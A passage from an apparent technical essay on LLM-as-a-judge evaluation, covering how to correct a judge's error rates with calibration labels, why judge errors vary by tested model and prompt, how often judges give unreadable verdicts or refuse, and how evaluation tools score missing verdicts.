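At 70%, the judge's and the reader's errors partly cancel, as they did in the earlier 1,000-answer example. At 90%, both lower the score, which comes out 10 points too low. Errors can also cancel within a single judge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which moved the measured rate by only 4 points.

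The product rule also explains why no statistical correction could repair Aamir and Bin Adil's substring bug. With *r1* at 1 and *r0* at 0, the reader's value was zero, so the correction would have required dividing by zero.

Evaluators who check the judge but not the reader can make the score less accurate when they correct it. Suppose an evaluator checks a sample of the judge's opinions by hand, correctly finds *q1* = 0.9 and *q0* = 0.7, and applies those rates to the 68.7% that the pipeline reported. The result is 64.5%, which is 5.5 points too low, while the uncorrected score was only 1.3 points off. Estimating the error rates from the stored labels avoids this problem and removes the need for the product rule, which would fail if, say, the reader misread mostly hedged opinions and the judge hedged mostly when it was wrong.

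### How many human labels it takes

Evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a calibration sample, a set of answers that have both a human label and a stored one. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. It rests on the approximate variance of the corrected score:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

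Here *n* is the number of answers that only the chain has labelled, and *m1* and *m0* are the numbers of calibration answers that people labelled correct and incorrect. Running the judge on more answers shrinks the first term, but only more human labels shrink the other two. The interval calculation also adds one success and one failure to each calibration count, so that a judge with no errors in a small sample isn't treated as perfect.

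Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with *q1* = 0.9 and *q0* = 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. They repeated this 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The 95% intervals around the corrected score contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few levels of accuracy where the judge's errors cancelled out. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the correction reduced the error in the average win rate for all six models tested, though the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

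The split between correct and incorrect calibration answers matters too. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each and then choosing the rest so that

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

For the judge above with a reported score of 72%, this means about 80 incorrect and 120 correct answers out of 200. Too few of either kind can ruin the result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three negative labels for one of its catalogues, and three of the four corrected scores for that catalogue fell below zero.

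Evaluators can choose the mix of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration sample because the formula needs the judge's error rates, not the share of correct answers, to be the same there as in the test set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which argues for a rival method, tested calibration samples whose share of correct answers differed from the test set's. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average, while the rival method was off by up to 14 points.

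People could also skip the judge and average their own labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than that, assuming unlimited judge labels and equal sensitivity and specificity. Both rates must exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction does better only if the tested model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%.

### When a judge's errors depend on the model

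Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them to compare models saves a lot of labelling. The most serious objection is that this assumes the judge makes the same errors on every model's outputs.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, checked this assumption by testing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge received each model's reasoning with the final letter removed and judged whether it led to the right answer. It wrote its own reasoning first and then "Yes" or "No" under a schema, so the measured errors come from the judge and not from reading its verdict. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, Fiedler applied the error rates from Qwen's answers to both models, as a team might when testing a new model against one whose answers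 it has already labelled.

The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

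In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimated gap also had the wrong sign, at −21.8.

The algebra makes this failure unavoidable. When two models share error rates, *q0* drops out of the difference between their corrected scores:

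corrected difference = (difference in reported scores) / J

The shared correction divides the gap between two models' scores by a positive number, so it can't change which model ranks higher. If the raw scores rank the models wrongly, the correction keeps the wrong order and widens the gap, here from 12.7 points to 12.7/0.38, or about 33.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's *J* and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. Those checks would have given clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that didn't exist. A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's scores put Gemma ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, but rated the two models at about 72% and 70% when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%.

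This judge's task was unusually awkward because the judge assessed reasoning, while the true label came from the final letter. If a model reached the right letter through poor reasoning and the judge marked it wrong, that would count as a judge error. An ordinary judge with a reference answer should do better.

But the objection doesn't depend on that design. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 real software issues, with automated tests as the reference. The three judges, which were given the finished code changes, were more likely to accept a failed change if it came from a more capable agent, presumably because its failures looked more convincing. Correcting the new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is probably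 noise from dividing by small values of *J*, since in about a quarter of Li's resampled datasets at least one *J* was zero or negative and the calculation broke down.

### Calibrating each model separately

Labeling some answers from every tested model helps, but the last row of the table above shows that it isn't enough on its own. Gemma's *J* was near zero in biology, so although the separate correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8.

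Prediction-powered inference handles weak judges better. In its basic form, the evaluator takes the chain's score on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the chain's average error on the labelled ones. If the chain's score is 68.7% and it scores the labelled answers 2 points lower than people do, the estimate is 70.7%. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, made a similar adjustment to numerical scores. Its lenient judges scored model-written solutions 6 to 18 points above the human graders, and subtracting each judge's offset largely restored the pass rates.

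A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the chain only to adjust them:

estimate = human average + λ × (chain's score on unlabelled answers − chain's score on labelled answers)

The weight λ depends on how closely the chain's labels follow the human ones. For a useless judge, λ falls to about zero, leaving the average of the human labels as the estimate. Because the estimate doesn't divide by *J*, a weak judge adds little information without making the estimate much worse.

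The difference is large even for the chain in the worked case, with its *J* of 0.564. Suppose the true accuracy is 70%, people label a random 200 answers, and the chain labels another 1,000. The standard variance formulas give these approximate 95% margins:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10.7 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±6.7 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
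| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

The chain's 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 70 human labels, because that is how many more it would take to get from 6.4 to 5.5 points with people alone. With a perfect parser, they would be equivalent to about 90. Misreading a few per cent of verdicts therefore loses the equivalent of roughly 20 human labels in this example, which is a practical reason to repair the parser even when a correction is available.

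Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that basic prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge, given a large random calibration sample. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The Rogan–Gladen 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which leaves the win rate almost unknown. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, but averaging the same 41 to 49 human votes without a judge should give intervals roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have contributed nothing. GPT-4o-mini's *J* was 0.43 for one pair of models and 0.14 for another, which is further evidence against sharing error rates across pairs.

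PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's study. With Mistral Large as the judge, it estimated the maths difference at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true +0.3. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true lead of 4.8. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ depends mostly on the calibration labels, so an unlucky random split of the questions could explain the miss.

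Calibrating each model separately takes many more labelled answers. Fiedler's shared correction in maths used about 430, all from Qwen. When the same number was split between the two models, PPI++ produced an interval about 14 points wide, and doubling the number narrowed it to about 8. Calibrating ten models with 430 labels each would take 4,300 labels. Questions like these can be labelled automatically, but then a judge isn't needed to grade them.

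Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no stronger model available to judge them.

Using a judge tends to save even less labelling when comparing two versions of one system. The versions succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so labelling both on the same tasks already gives a fairly precise estimate of the difference. Under simplifying assumptions, Li shows that if the versions' results have a correlation of *r* and the judge's errors are unrelated, the judge's contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r*. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only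 5%.

### Rates that belong to one pipeline

Changing the judge's prompt can change error rates even when the judge and the tested model stay the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of "Yes" and "No" among the worked examples in a judge's prompt. Too many "Yes" examples inflated accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points, although the answers being judged were identical. A calibration sample collected with one prompt therefore provides little information about error rates under another.

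A chain's error rate can also vary with the prompt given to the tested model. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied a scoring chain in which rules labelled most of the tested models' responses directly and passed the ambiguous ones to a judge. The chain had to detect unsupported claims about nonexistent cities, films and scientists. Over 288 responses it had an F1 of 0.916, which most evaluators would accept, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each of those two rates was based on only 21 to 38 true negatives, so chance could explain much of the spread.

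A larger check on 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. In the chain's results, expressing confidence in a model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, but the rise was only 2.3 points under the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on another comparison, using 48 calibration labels per prompt. The correction lowered the estimate from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, while the reference labels gave 7.0. Another language model produced the reference labels, so the study measures disagreement between automatic graders, not error against human judgement.

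Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates between two prompts would take about 292 true negatives for each. Few evaluators will collect that many every time they edit a prompt. Changing the parser takes much less work, because the human labels and the judge's stored opinions remain valid. The evaluator only has to run the new parser over the calibration opinions and recalculate the chain's sensitivity and specificity.

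## How often judges give no readable verdict, and why

A new parser can recover a verdict from a stored reply only if the reply contains one. Some judges almost always give a verdict, while others give none in a third of their replies. Rewording the prompt can raise a single judge's failure rate from almost zero to more than half.

### Rates from zero to over 80%

Several studies counted failures in the judges' own outputs, not in the tested models' answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges rate answers from 1 to 10 to see how irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer, shift the scores. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same instruction in two wordings and counted refusals separately from malformed replies. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) checked whether safety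 judges' verdicts flip after rewrites. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) had a judge label 72,620 outputs for safety.

The table sets their rates beside those from three studies of judges introduced earlier.

| Study | Judge | Task | Requested format | Reader | No readable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Rate an answer | One whole number, 1 to 10 | Regular expression | 0.9% |
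| | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | Same | Same | 2.6% |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compare two answers on five criteria | Five verdict lines | Tolerant rules | 0.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | Same | Same | Same | 12.4% |
| | Phi-4-mini | Same | Same | Same | 37.3% |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Kimi K3 | Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | Strict parser | 0.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet | Same | Same | Same | 47.1% (24.7% refused, 22.4% malformed) |
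| *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* | Most of 12 selected judges | Detect harmful or incorrect content | JSON | JSON parser | About 1% |
| | Selected judges of up to 32 billion parameters | Detect successful jailbreaks, with worked examples in the prompt | Same | Same | 15% to 26% |
| *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support* | gpt-oss-20b | Find errors in code comments | JSON | JSON parser | Over 20% |
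| | Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning step by step | Same, in Dutch | Same | Same | Over 80% (empty records) |
| *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* | Gemini Flash | Judge safety after a rewrite | JSON | JSON parser | 20.8% |
| *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* | The study's one judge | Judge safety | JSON | JSON parser, then keyword search | 0 of 72,620 |

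These rates depend on the parser as well as the judge. Across the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE*, only 76.9% of replies followed the requested format exactly, but the parser recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. A parser that accepted only the exact format would have reported more than twice as many failures. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the format in 94.6% of replies when asked for five verdicts at once, but in only 72.9% when asked for one. The prompt forbade any other text, so the replies that broke the format probably included explanations. The parser still recovered 99.8% of those single verdicts.

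The 1% rate for the 12 selected judges comes from models that had already been screened for valid output. The researchers had 37 models each judge 15 inoffensive answers and kept the 30 that produced valid JSON at least 90% of the time. That threshold allows one failure in 15 replies, so a judge with a true failure rate of 10% would pass about 55% of the time. They then cut the 30 to 12, mainly on accuracy and speed.

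A plain request for JSON can be enough to get readable verdicts, even without a schema to enforce it. One judge prompted this way had no failures in 72,620 outputs.

### What an unreadable verdict looks like

Xu and colleagues told their judges to output a single integer and nothing else. GPT-4.1 had the lowest failure rate, and 42% of its failures were scores given in words, such as "Score: high". Another 26% were numbers outside the scale, such as 0 or 11, and 21% were ranges, such as "7–8". In the remaining 11%, the reply ended before the score.

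A judge can also invent a label. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, judges had to label two statements "similar" or "not_similar", but GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral NeMo 12B sometimes answered "somewhat_similar". A stricter parser wouldn't help, because the reply is already readable. If this happens often, it may be worth adding a middle label.

Formatting errors are easier to repair. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces inside JSON keys and labels. The researchers made their parser more tolerant because they didn't want to exclude a leading model for such errors.

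Some judges copy the template without filling it in. Two of the prompts in *PRIMEAPE* show the line "Relevance: A/B/Tie", and a judge may return that line unchanged or shorten it to "B/Tie". The parser rejects both but accepts "A/B/Tie: B", where the judge has made a choice.

A reply can also contain too many verdicts. If a judge writes "Relevance: A" near the top and "Relevance: Tie" at the end, this parser treats the verdict as invalid. The cascade in *SLMJury* normally takes the last match at the level where it finds one, so it can read a verdict despite the same kind of conflict.

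People can't always recover the verdict from the judge's reasons either. Annotators read 390 rationales written by the judges in *PRIMEAPE*, without seeing the answers being compared, and tried to say which answer each rationale favoured. They chose "Can't tell" for 7.7%, and their notes mention ungrammatical Norwegian and Urdu. They found reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8%. If a second model had to read verdicts from such rationales without a verdict line, it would have to guess or record no verdict for about one in thirteen.

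### Cut-offs, loops and empty records

Xu and colleagues capped replies at 16 tokens, which is enough for "Score: 8" but cuts off a judge that begins "This response correctly identifies the forest and explains its reasoning, so I would" before it gives a score. Between 0.1% and 0.8% of replies reached the cap, depending on the judge. The breakdown of failures by cause is only approximate. For Qwen3-14B, cut-offs supposedly caused 47% of a 1.8% failure rate, or about 0.85% of all replies, but only 0.4% of its replies reached the cap.

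A higher cap fixes this kind of failure but does little for a judge stuck in a loop. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support*, judges had to list the errors in a code comment as JSON, and some repeated themselves until the reply hit its limit. Ayyagari blamed the same kind of runaway text for Gemini's 24% failure rate in the pilot.

A count of parsing errors misses records whose fields are all empty, because they still parse. In most settings, nearly all of Qwen3-VL-235B's output was valid JSON, but when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, more than 60% of its Polish records and more than 80% of its Dutch records were empty.

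Splitting a judgement into several calls creates more chances for failure. The same study included a version with seven calls per comment, each covering a few kinds of error. If each call fails independently 5% of the time, only about 70% of comments get all seven results.

### How much depends on the prompt

*PRIMEAPE* tested three prompts that asked for the same five verdicts but differed in wording and format. One asked for numbered lines with longer labels, another for bulleted lines and the third for plain lines. The table shows the percentage of English verdicts that the parser could not recover.

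| Judge | Numbered lines | Bulleted lines | Plain lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.7 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0 | 47.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6 | 68.7 | 79.4 |

No prompt worked for every judge. The bulleted and plain prompts both show "A/B/Tie" as the text to replace. Copying that text instead of choosing a verdict might explain Qwen2.5-7B's results, but Phi-4-mini had almost no trouble with the plain prompt.

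The failures also affected how well the judges scored. Phi-4-mini ranked second of twelve in agreement with human preferences under the numbered prompt and eleventh under the bulleted one, partly because the study counted unreadable verdicts as errors. Phi-4-mini's failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

Larger judges generally give readable verdicts more often. The three smallest open judges had the lowest shares of readable verdicts across all seven languages, between 63% and 74%. But Qwen2.5-72B had a lower share (87.6%) than Qwen3-32B (95.2%), a model less than half its size.

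Asking for reasons before the verdicts raised the share of readable verdicts from those three small judges by 10.9 percentage points on average, but cut Llama-3.1-70B's share from 97.9% to 83.5%. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the failure rates of some judges of code comments, including LongCat Flash Chat, whose rate rose in all five languages. Evaluators can't assume that a longer reply will be easier or harder to read.

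When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers and changed nothing else, Llama-3.1-70B's share of readable verdicts fell from 97.9% to 71.9%. The prompt can't easily explain this drop. I suspect the cause was technical, because the study reached its judges through OpenRouter, a service that can send requests for one model to different hosts, which may run it with different settings. Evaluators who use such a service should check the failure rate in every run.

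Better prompts didn't fix the failures in Yoruba, where between 23% and 26% of verdicts were unreadable under all three.

### Failures in newer judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested several judges released in 2026, and some gave malformed replies more often than much older models did. When asked whether a statement was correct and told to reply only "YES" or "NO", Qwen3.8-27B gave malformed replies 11.4% of the time, GLM-5.2 4.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 4.2%. Llama 3 8B, a small older model, gave none.

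One possible cause is the 1,024-token limit applied to every judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose a single generous limit because a tight one cuts off any judge that writes a preamble. But a model that reasons at length before answering could still run out of tokens, and they did not measure how often judges reached the limit. Rerunning the judges with a limit of 8,000 tokens would show whether they have trouble with the format or are only running out of tokens.

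Two newer models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, gave no malformed replies on any of the four tasks. The rate of malformed replies also varied by task. When judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, no judge's rate exceeded 0.8%. When they had to pick the more relevant of two passages, the median rate was 0.7%, but Gemma 4 31B reached 9.2%. Choosing between passages requires reading more text, and the prompt doesn't let a judge declare a tie.

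### Refusals and "cannot tell"

Many pipelines record refusals as parsing failures, although formatting isn't the cause. In a refusal, the judge, or a filter run by its provider, declines to assess the answer. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, GPT-4o, Gemini and especially Llama 3.3 70B occasionally refused to judge harmful content, most often with the simplest prompt. Filters blocked so many inputs before they reached o1, o1-mini and o3-mini that the researchers dropped all three models.

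Bellibatlu and colleagues report refusal rates separately, counting only replies that the provider flagged as refusals. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the passage comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. The other 23 judges refused none, and neither Claude model refused anything on the other three tasks. The passages came from a collection of COVID-19 research, so a filter meant to block dangerous biology may have reacted to the subject, though the task was only to pick the more relevant text.

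Some of the strongest judges therefore still refuse, and a more capable model may refuse more, since the less capable Claude Haiku refused nothing. The remedy is usually to change the judge or the provider's settings, because no parser can recover a verdict the judge never gave. Safety grading doesn't always provoke refusals, as the 72,620 labelled outputs show.

Much less data exists on how often judges answer that they cannot tell, mainly because few prompts allow it. In *PRIMEAPE*, the human annotators could choose "I am not sure", but the judges could choose only A, B or Tie. When a prompt leaves out the unsure option, a rate of zero doesn't mean that the judge would never have chosen it.

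Aamir and Bin Adil allowed their judge to return UNCLEAR. In their pilot of 200 exchanges, UNCLEAR and RETRACTED together accounted for 11 verdicts, so the judge abstained in at most 5.5% of cases. In one case they describe, the judge mistakenly returned UNCLEAR after the tested model rejected the user's objection and restated its answer in unusual words.

Judges seem to avoid even ties, which are a milder option than abstaining. In *PRIMEAPE*, when the five best judges all agreed with each other but not with the human annotator, 57% of the cases were ones where they preferred one answer and the human saw a tie. Judges given a "cannot tell" label may therefore use it less often than the difficulty of the task would justify.

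### Failures gather on particular items

The available evidence suggests that verdict failures don't occur at random, so discarding them could bias a score as well as make it less precise.

Ayyagari's pilot is a good test of whether failures cluster on particular items, because each judge assessed each item ten times. If 24% of Gemini's replies had failed at random, only about 27% of items would have kept at least nine of their ten verdicts. Most items kept that many, so the failures must have been concentrated on a minority of items, although Ayyagari found no obvious feature that those items shared.

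In *PRIMEAPE*, judges that gave no readable verdict on a comparison also tended to give none when the answers were swapped. Qwen2.5-7B gave a readable verdict 73.2% of the time in the original order and 74.0% in the reversed order. If the failures were unrelated, both verdicts would be readable for about 54% of comparisons, but the actual figure was 60.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the expected figure was 58% and the actual figure was 65.0%. Some of this overlap arises because failures are more common in certain languages. The rest suggests that certain comparisons are hard for a judge to answer in the required format in either order.

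The jailbreak results include such items. Each contained a plainly worded request with its answer and an attempted attack with its own answer. In the published example, the plain request asks for help with extortion and the attack is full of stray symbols and code. With the longest prompt, selected judges of up to 32 billion parameters produced correct JSON for only 74% to 85% of these items, compared with about 99% elsewhere. There were only 34 items, so each judge failed on between five and nine. All the commercial judges handled them reliably.

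Xu and colleagues could safely ignore their unreadable scores because these were rare and the effect was large. Adding irrelevant negative cues to answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by about 0.7 points. Even if 2.6% of scores were missing both with and without the cues, and every missing original score was really a 1 and every missing score after a negative cue was really a 10, the drop would still be about 0.45 points. Xu and colleagues argue instead that the mix of causes was almost the same for original answers and for answers with an irrelevant cue added. A similar mix doesn't establish that the failure rates were equal, or that the unreadable scores would have resembled the readable ones.

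Differences between tested models are usually smaller, and refusals can distort them. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 dangerous requests, and the first gives 200 harmful answers and the second 100. The judge refuses to assess a quarter of the harmful answers and labels everything else correctly. If the evaluator discards the refusals, the models' measured rates of harmful answers fall from 20% and 10% to 15.8% and 7.7%. Both models look safer than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 8.

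These studies mostly report failures by judge, language, task or prompt, so they don't show whether verdicts are missing more often for one tested model than for another. An evaluator can check this by counting missing verdicts for each tested model, using labels the pipeline has already stored.

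## How a missing verdict is scored

After counting each tested model's missing verdicts, an evaluator still has to decide how they should affect its score. Ayyagari left out the 24% of Gemini's pilot replies that had no readable verdict and calculated its results from the rest. Suppose a judge with the same failure rate is asked to mark 1,000 answers correct or incorrect. It gives no readable verdict on 240 and marks 456 (60%) of the other 760 correct.

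| Treatment of the 240 missing verdicts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 45.6% |
| Give half credit | 57.6% |
| Guess at random between the two labels | 57.6% on average |
| Exclude | 60.0% |
| Count as correct | 69.6% |

Few evaluators would report the last figure, but it is the highest score the missing verdicts allow.

### Lower and upper bounds

Let *m* be the share of verdicts that are missing, *f* the favourable share of the readable ones, and *u* the share of the missing ones that would have been favourable. With every verdict available, the score would have been

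score = (1 − m)f + mu

Nobody knows *u*, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, so

(1 − m)f ≤ score ≤ (1 − m)f + m

In the example, the lower bound is 0.76 × 0.60 = 0.456, and adding 0.24 gives the upper bound, 0.696. The gap between the bounds always equals *m*. Adding more questions reduces sampling error but does not narrow this gap.

Each convention is a guess at *u*. Counting missing verdicts as wrong sets it to 0, and giving half credit sets it to 0.5. Excluding them sets it equal to *f*, which also assumes something about the judge, namely that it would have treated the unreadable cases just like the readable ones. The bounds don't account for the judge's own mistakes, which need a separate correction.

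A common robustness check gives every unreadable rating the same label, or drops them all, and it covers a narrower range of outcomes than the bounds do. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models. Overall, 5.8% were unreadable, and for the smallest model 23% were. Counting the unreadable ratings as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed a model's error rate by at most 6.1 points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven. However, about half the items in the larger of the two samples were truly positive, so giving every unreadable rating the same label gets roughly half of them right, whichever label it is. With 23% unreadable, the full range for the error rate, from all of those ratings being right to all being wrong, is 23 points wide.

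### Count as wrong, or exclude

*STEMBIND* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts invalid answers as wrong. The benchmark tests models on visual puzzles, and its parser reads the tested model's answer, not a judge's verdict. The parser looks for an option letter inside an answer tag and accepts an untagged letter if there is only one candidate. Responses with several letters, a malformed answer or no final answer score zero. Every model is therefore scored on the same questions, and none can gain by leaving the hard ones blank. The drawback is that a solved puzzle with a garbled final answer scores the same as an unsolved one.

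Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) say in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* that they exclude unparseable answers. They tested 53 models on simple arithmetic, checked their parser by hand on 500 responses, and reported a success rate of 98.7%. Of the failures, 47% contained several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were pathological, such as endless repetition. They call these failures "genuine model issues" and give that as a reason for excluding them.

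If the parser is at fault, excluding an unparseable answer keeps the parser's mistake from lowering the model's score, but if the model is at fault, there seems to be a good case for marking it down. Exclusion is especially awkward in a study of overthinking, because it removes some of the runaway responses the study is about. Srivastava and colleagues' published pseudocode adds every response to the total, which would count unparseable answers as wrong, so it isn't clear which rule produced their scores. With a failure rate of 1.3%, the difference is small on average.

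Excluding a missing verdict works best when its cause has nothing to do with the answer being judged, such as a server outage. Refusals by a judge are harder to handle. When Bellibatlu and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts under two wordings, they excluded any pair in which the judge refused. Scoring a refusal as disagreement would wrongly imply that the judge had given two conflicting verdicts. Treating refusal as a third label would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent.

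Excluding missing verdicts leaves each judge with a different set of items. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recalculated their comparisons on the items every judge had answered, and also reported a figure in which every refusal counted as disagreement. Evaluators could do the same for tested models. Using only the shared items makes the comparison fairer, but those items may be easier than the full set.

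### Half credit and random guesses

Half credit is a natural choice for pairwise comparisons, where it treats a missing verdict as a tie. It also makes some sense when a judge has abstained because the case is close. For other missing verdicts, it pulls every score towards 50%. If 24% of verdicts are missing, a model with 90% favourable verdicts among the rest drops to 80.4%, and a model with 10% rises to 19.6%.

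A random guess between two labels gives the same result on average but adds noise. In the 1,000-answer example, the 240 guesses would move the score by up to about 1.5 points either way in 95% of runs. Guessing is easier to justify when the missing item is the tested model's own answer to a multiple-choice question. With four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, so a model that leaves a question blank scores the same on average as one that picks a letter at random. There is no similar reason to guess a judge's verdict, because the judge isn't the model being tested.

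### Retry, or send to a human

Rerunning a judge after an unreadable reply can produce the missing verdict, so evaluators don't have to estimate its effect. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied the judge used in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares pairs of answers, and applied different retry rules to different judges. It did not retry after unreadable replies from GPT-4.1, but it reran 14 prompts for Claude several days later, and its program for Gemini requeued unreadable replies whenever a run resumed. Failure rates aren't comparable when judges get different numbers of attempts, so evaluators should choose one retry rule in advance.

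The study never filled in a verdict that was still missing. Each prompt needed a verdict in both answer orders, so one unreadable reply removed the prompt from every comparison involving that setting. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being unreadable, nearly 10% of prompts would drop out.

If failures were independent, one retry would cut a 24% failure rate to about 6%. In practice, failures cluster on particular items, so a retry usually recovers fewer verdicts than this. Retrying can also introduce bias. Suppose a judge would mark an answer incorrect in half of its replies, but runs out of tokens in half of those because it lists every fault. Its readable replies favour the answer two to one, so an evaluator who retries until a reply parses will record "correct" 67% of the time.

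A person can settle the cases that remain. Aamir and Bin Adil used their hand reading of RETRACTED and UNCLEAR verdicts only to check the judge, and left those verdicts out of their counts of right answers turning wrong and the reverse. Human labels can also go into the score, and a sample is often enough. In the example, suppose a person grades a random 60 of the 240 answers without a verdict and finds 24 of them correct. The estimate for *u* is 0.4, and the score becomes

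0.456 + 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.552

with a margin of about 2.6 points from having sampled the missing cases. The original bounds were 24 points apart. The score now mixes a human's standards with the judge's, so the same person should also grade some answers that the judge did label, to see whether the two differ.

### What common tools do by default

Many evaluators never choose a convention and simply use their software's default. In *Rollout Cards* (2026), Masters, Liu and Albrecht examined the April 2026 code of 50 widely used repositories for evaluating and training models. The table combines some of their findings with the current rule in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, as given in the institute's *Scoring Policy*.

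| Tool | What could not be read | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| FastChat, which runs MT-Bench | Judge's verdict | Stores −1 or "error", then leaves the item out |
| HELM | Judge's verdict | Skips the item |
| OpenAI Evals | Judge's verdict | Gives the lowest available score |
| promptfoo | Judge's verdict | Records a fail with a score of 0 |
| simple-evals, on SimpleQA | Judge's verdict | Records "not attempted" |
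| Inspect | Judge's verdict | Marks the item as unscored |
| simple-evals, on MMLU and GPQA | Tested model's answer | Counts it as wrong |

On MMLU and GPQA, lm-evaluation-harness avoids the issue by comparing the probabilities of the options, so it has no written answer to parse.

SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, has the oddest rule. When the judge's reply is unreadable, the code grades the item "not attempted", a label meant for a tested model that declines to answer. One of the benchmark's reported scores is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers, so that score leaves the item out.

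Inspect keeps the two kinds of failure separate, but its rule for panels of judges can still leave a biased sample. According to UK AISI's *model graded* page, a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it, and an unreadable reply doesn't count as a vote or lower that threshold. If one of three judges gives an unreadable reply, the other two have to agree or the item goes unscored. The unscored items are therefore likely to be the ones judges disagree about.

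Masters and colleagues found that none of the 50 repositories reports the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. Someone comparing two published scores usually can't tell which convention each one used.

### How two models change places

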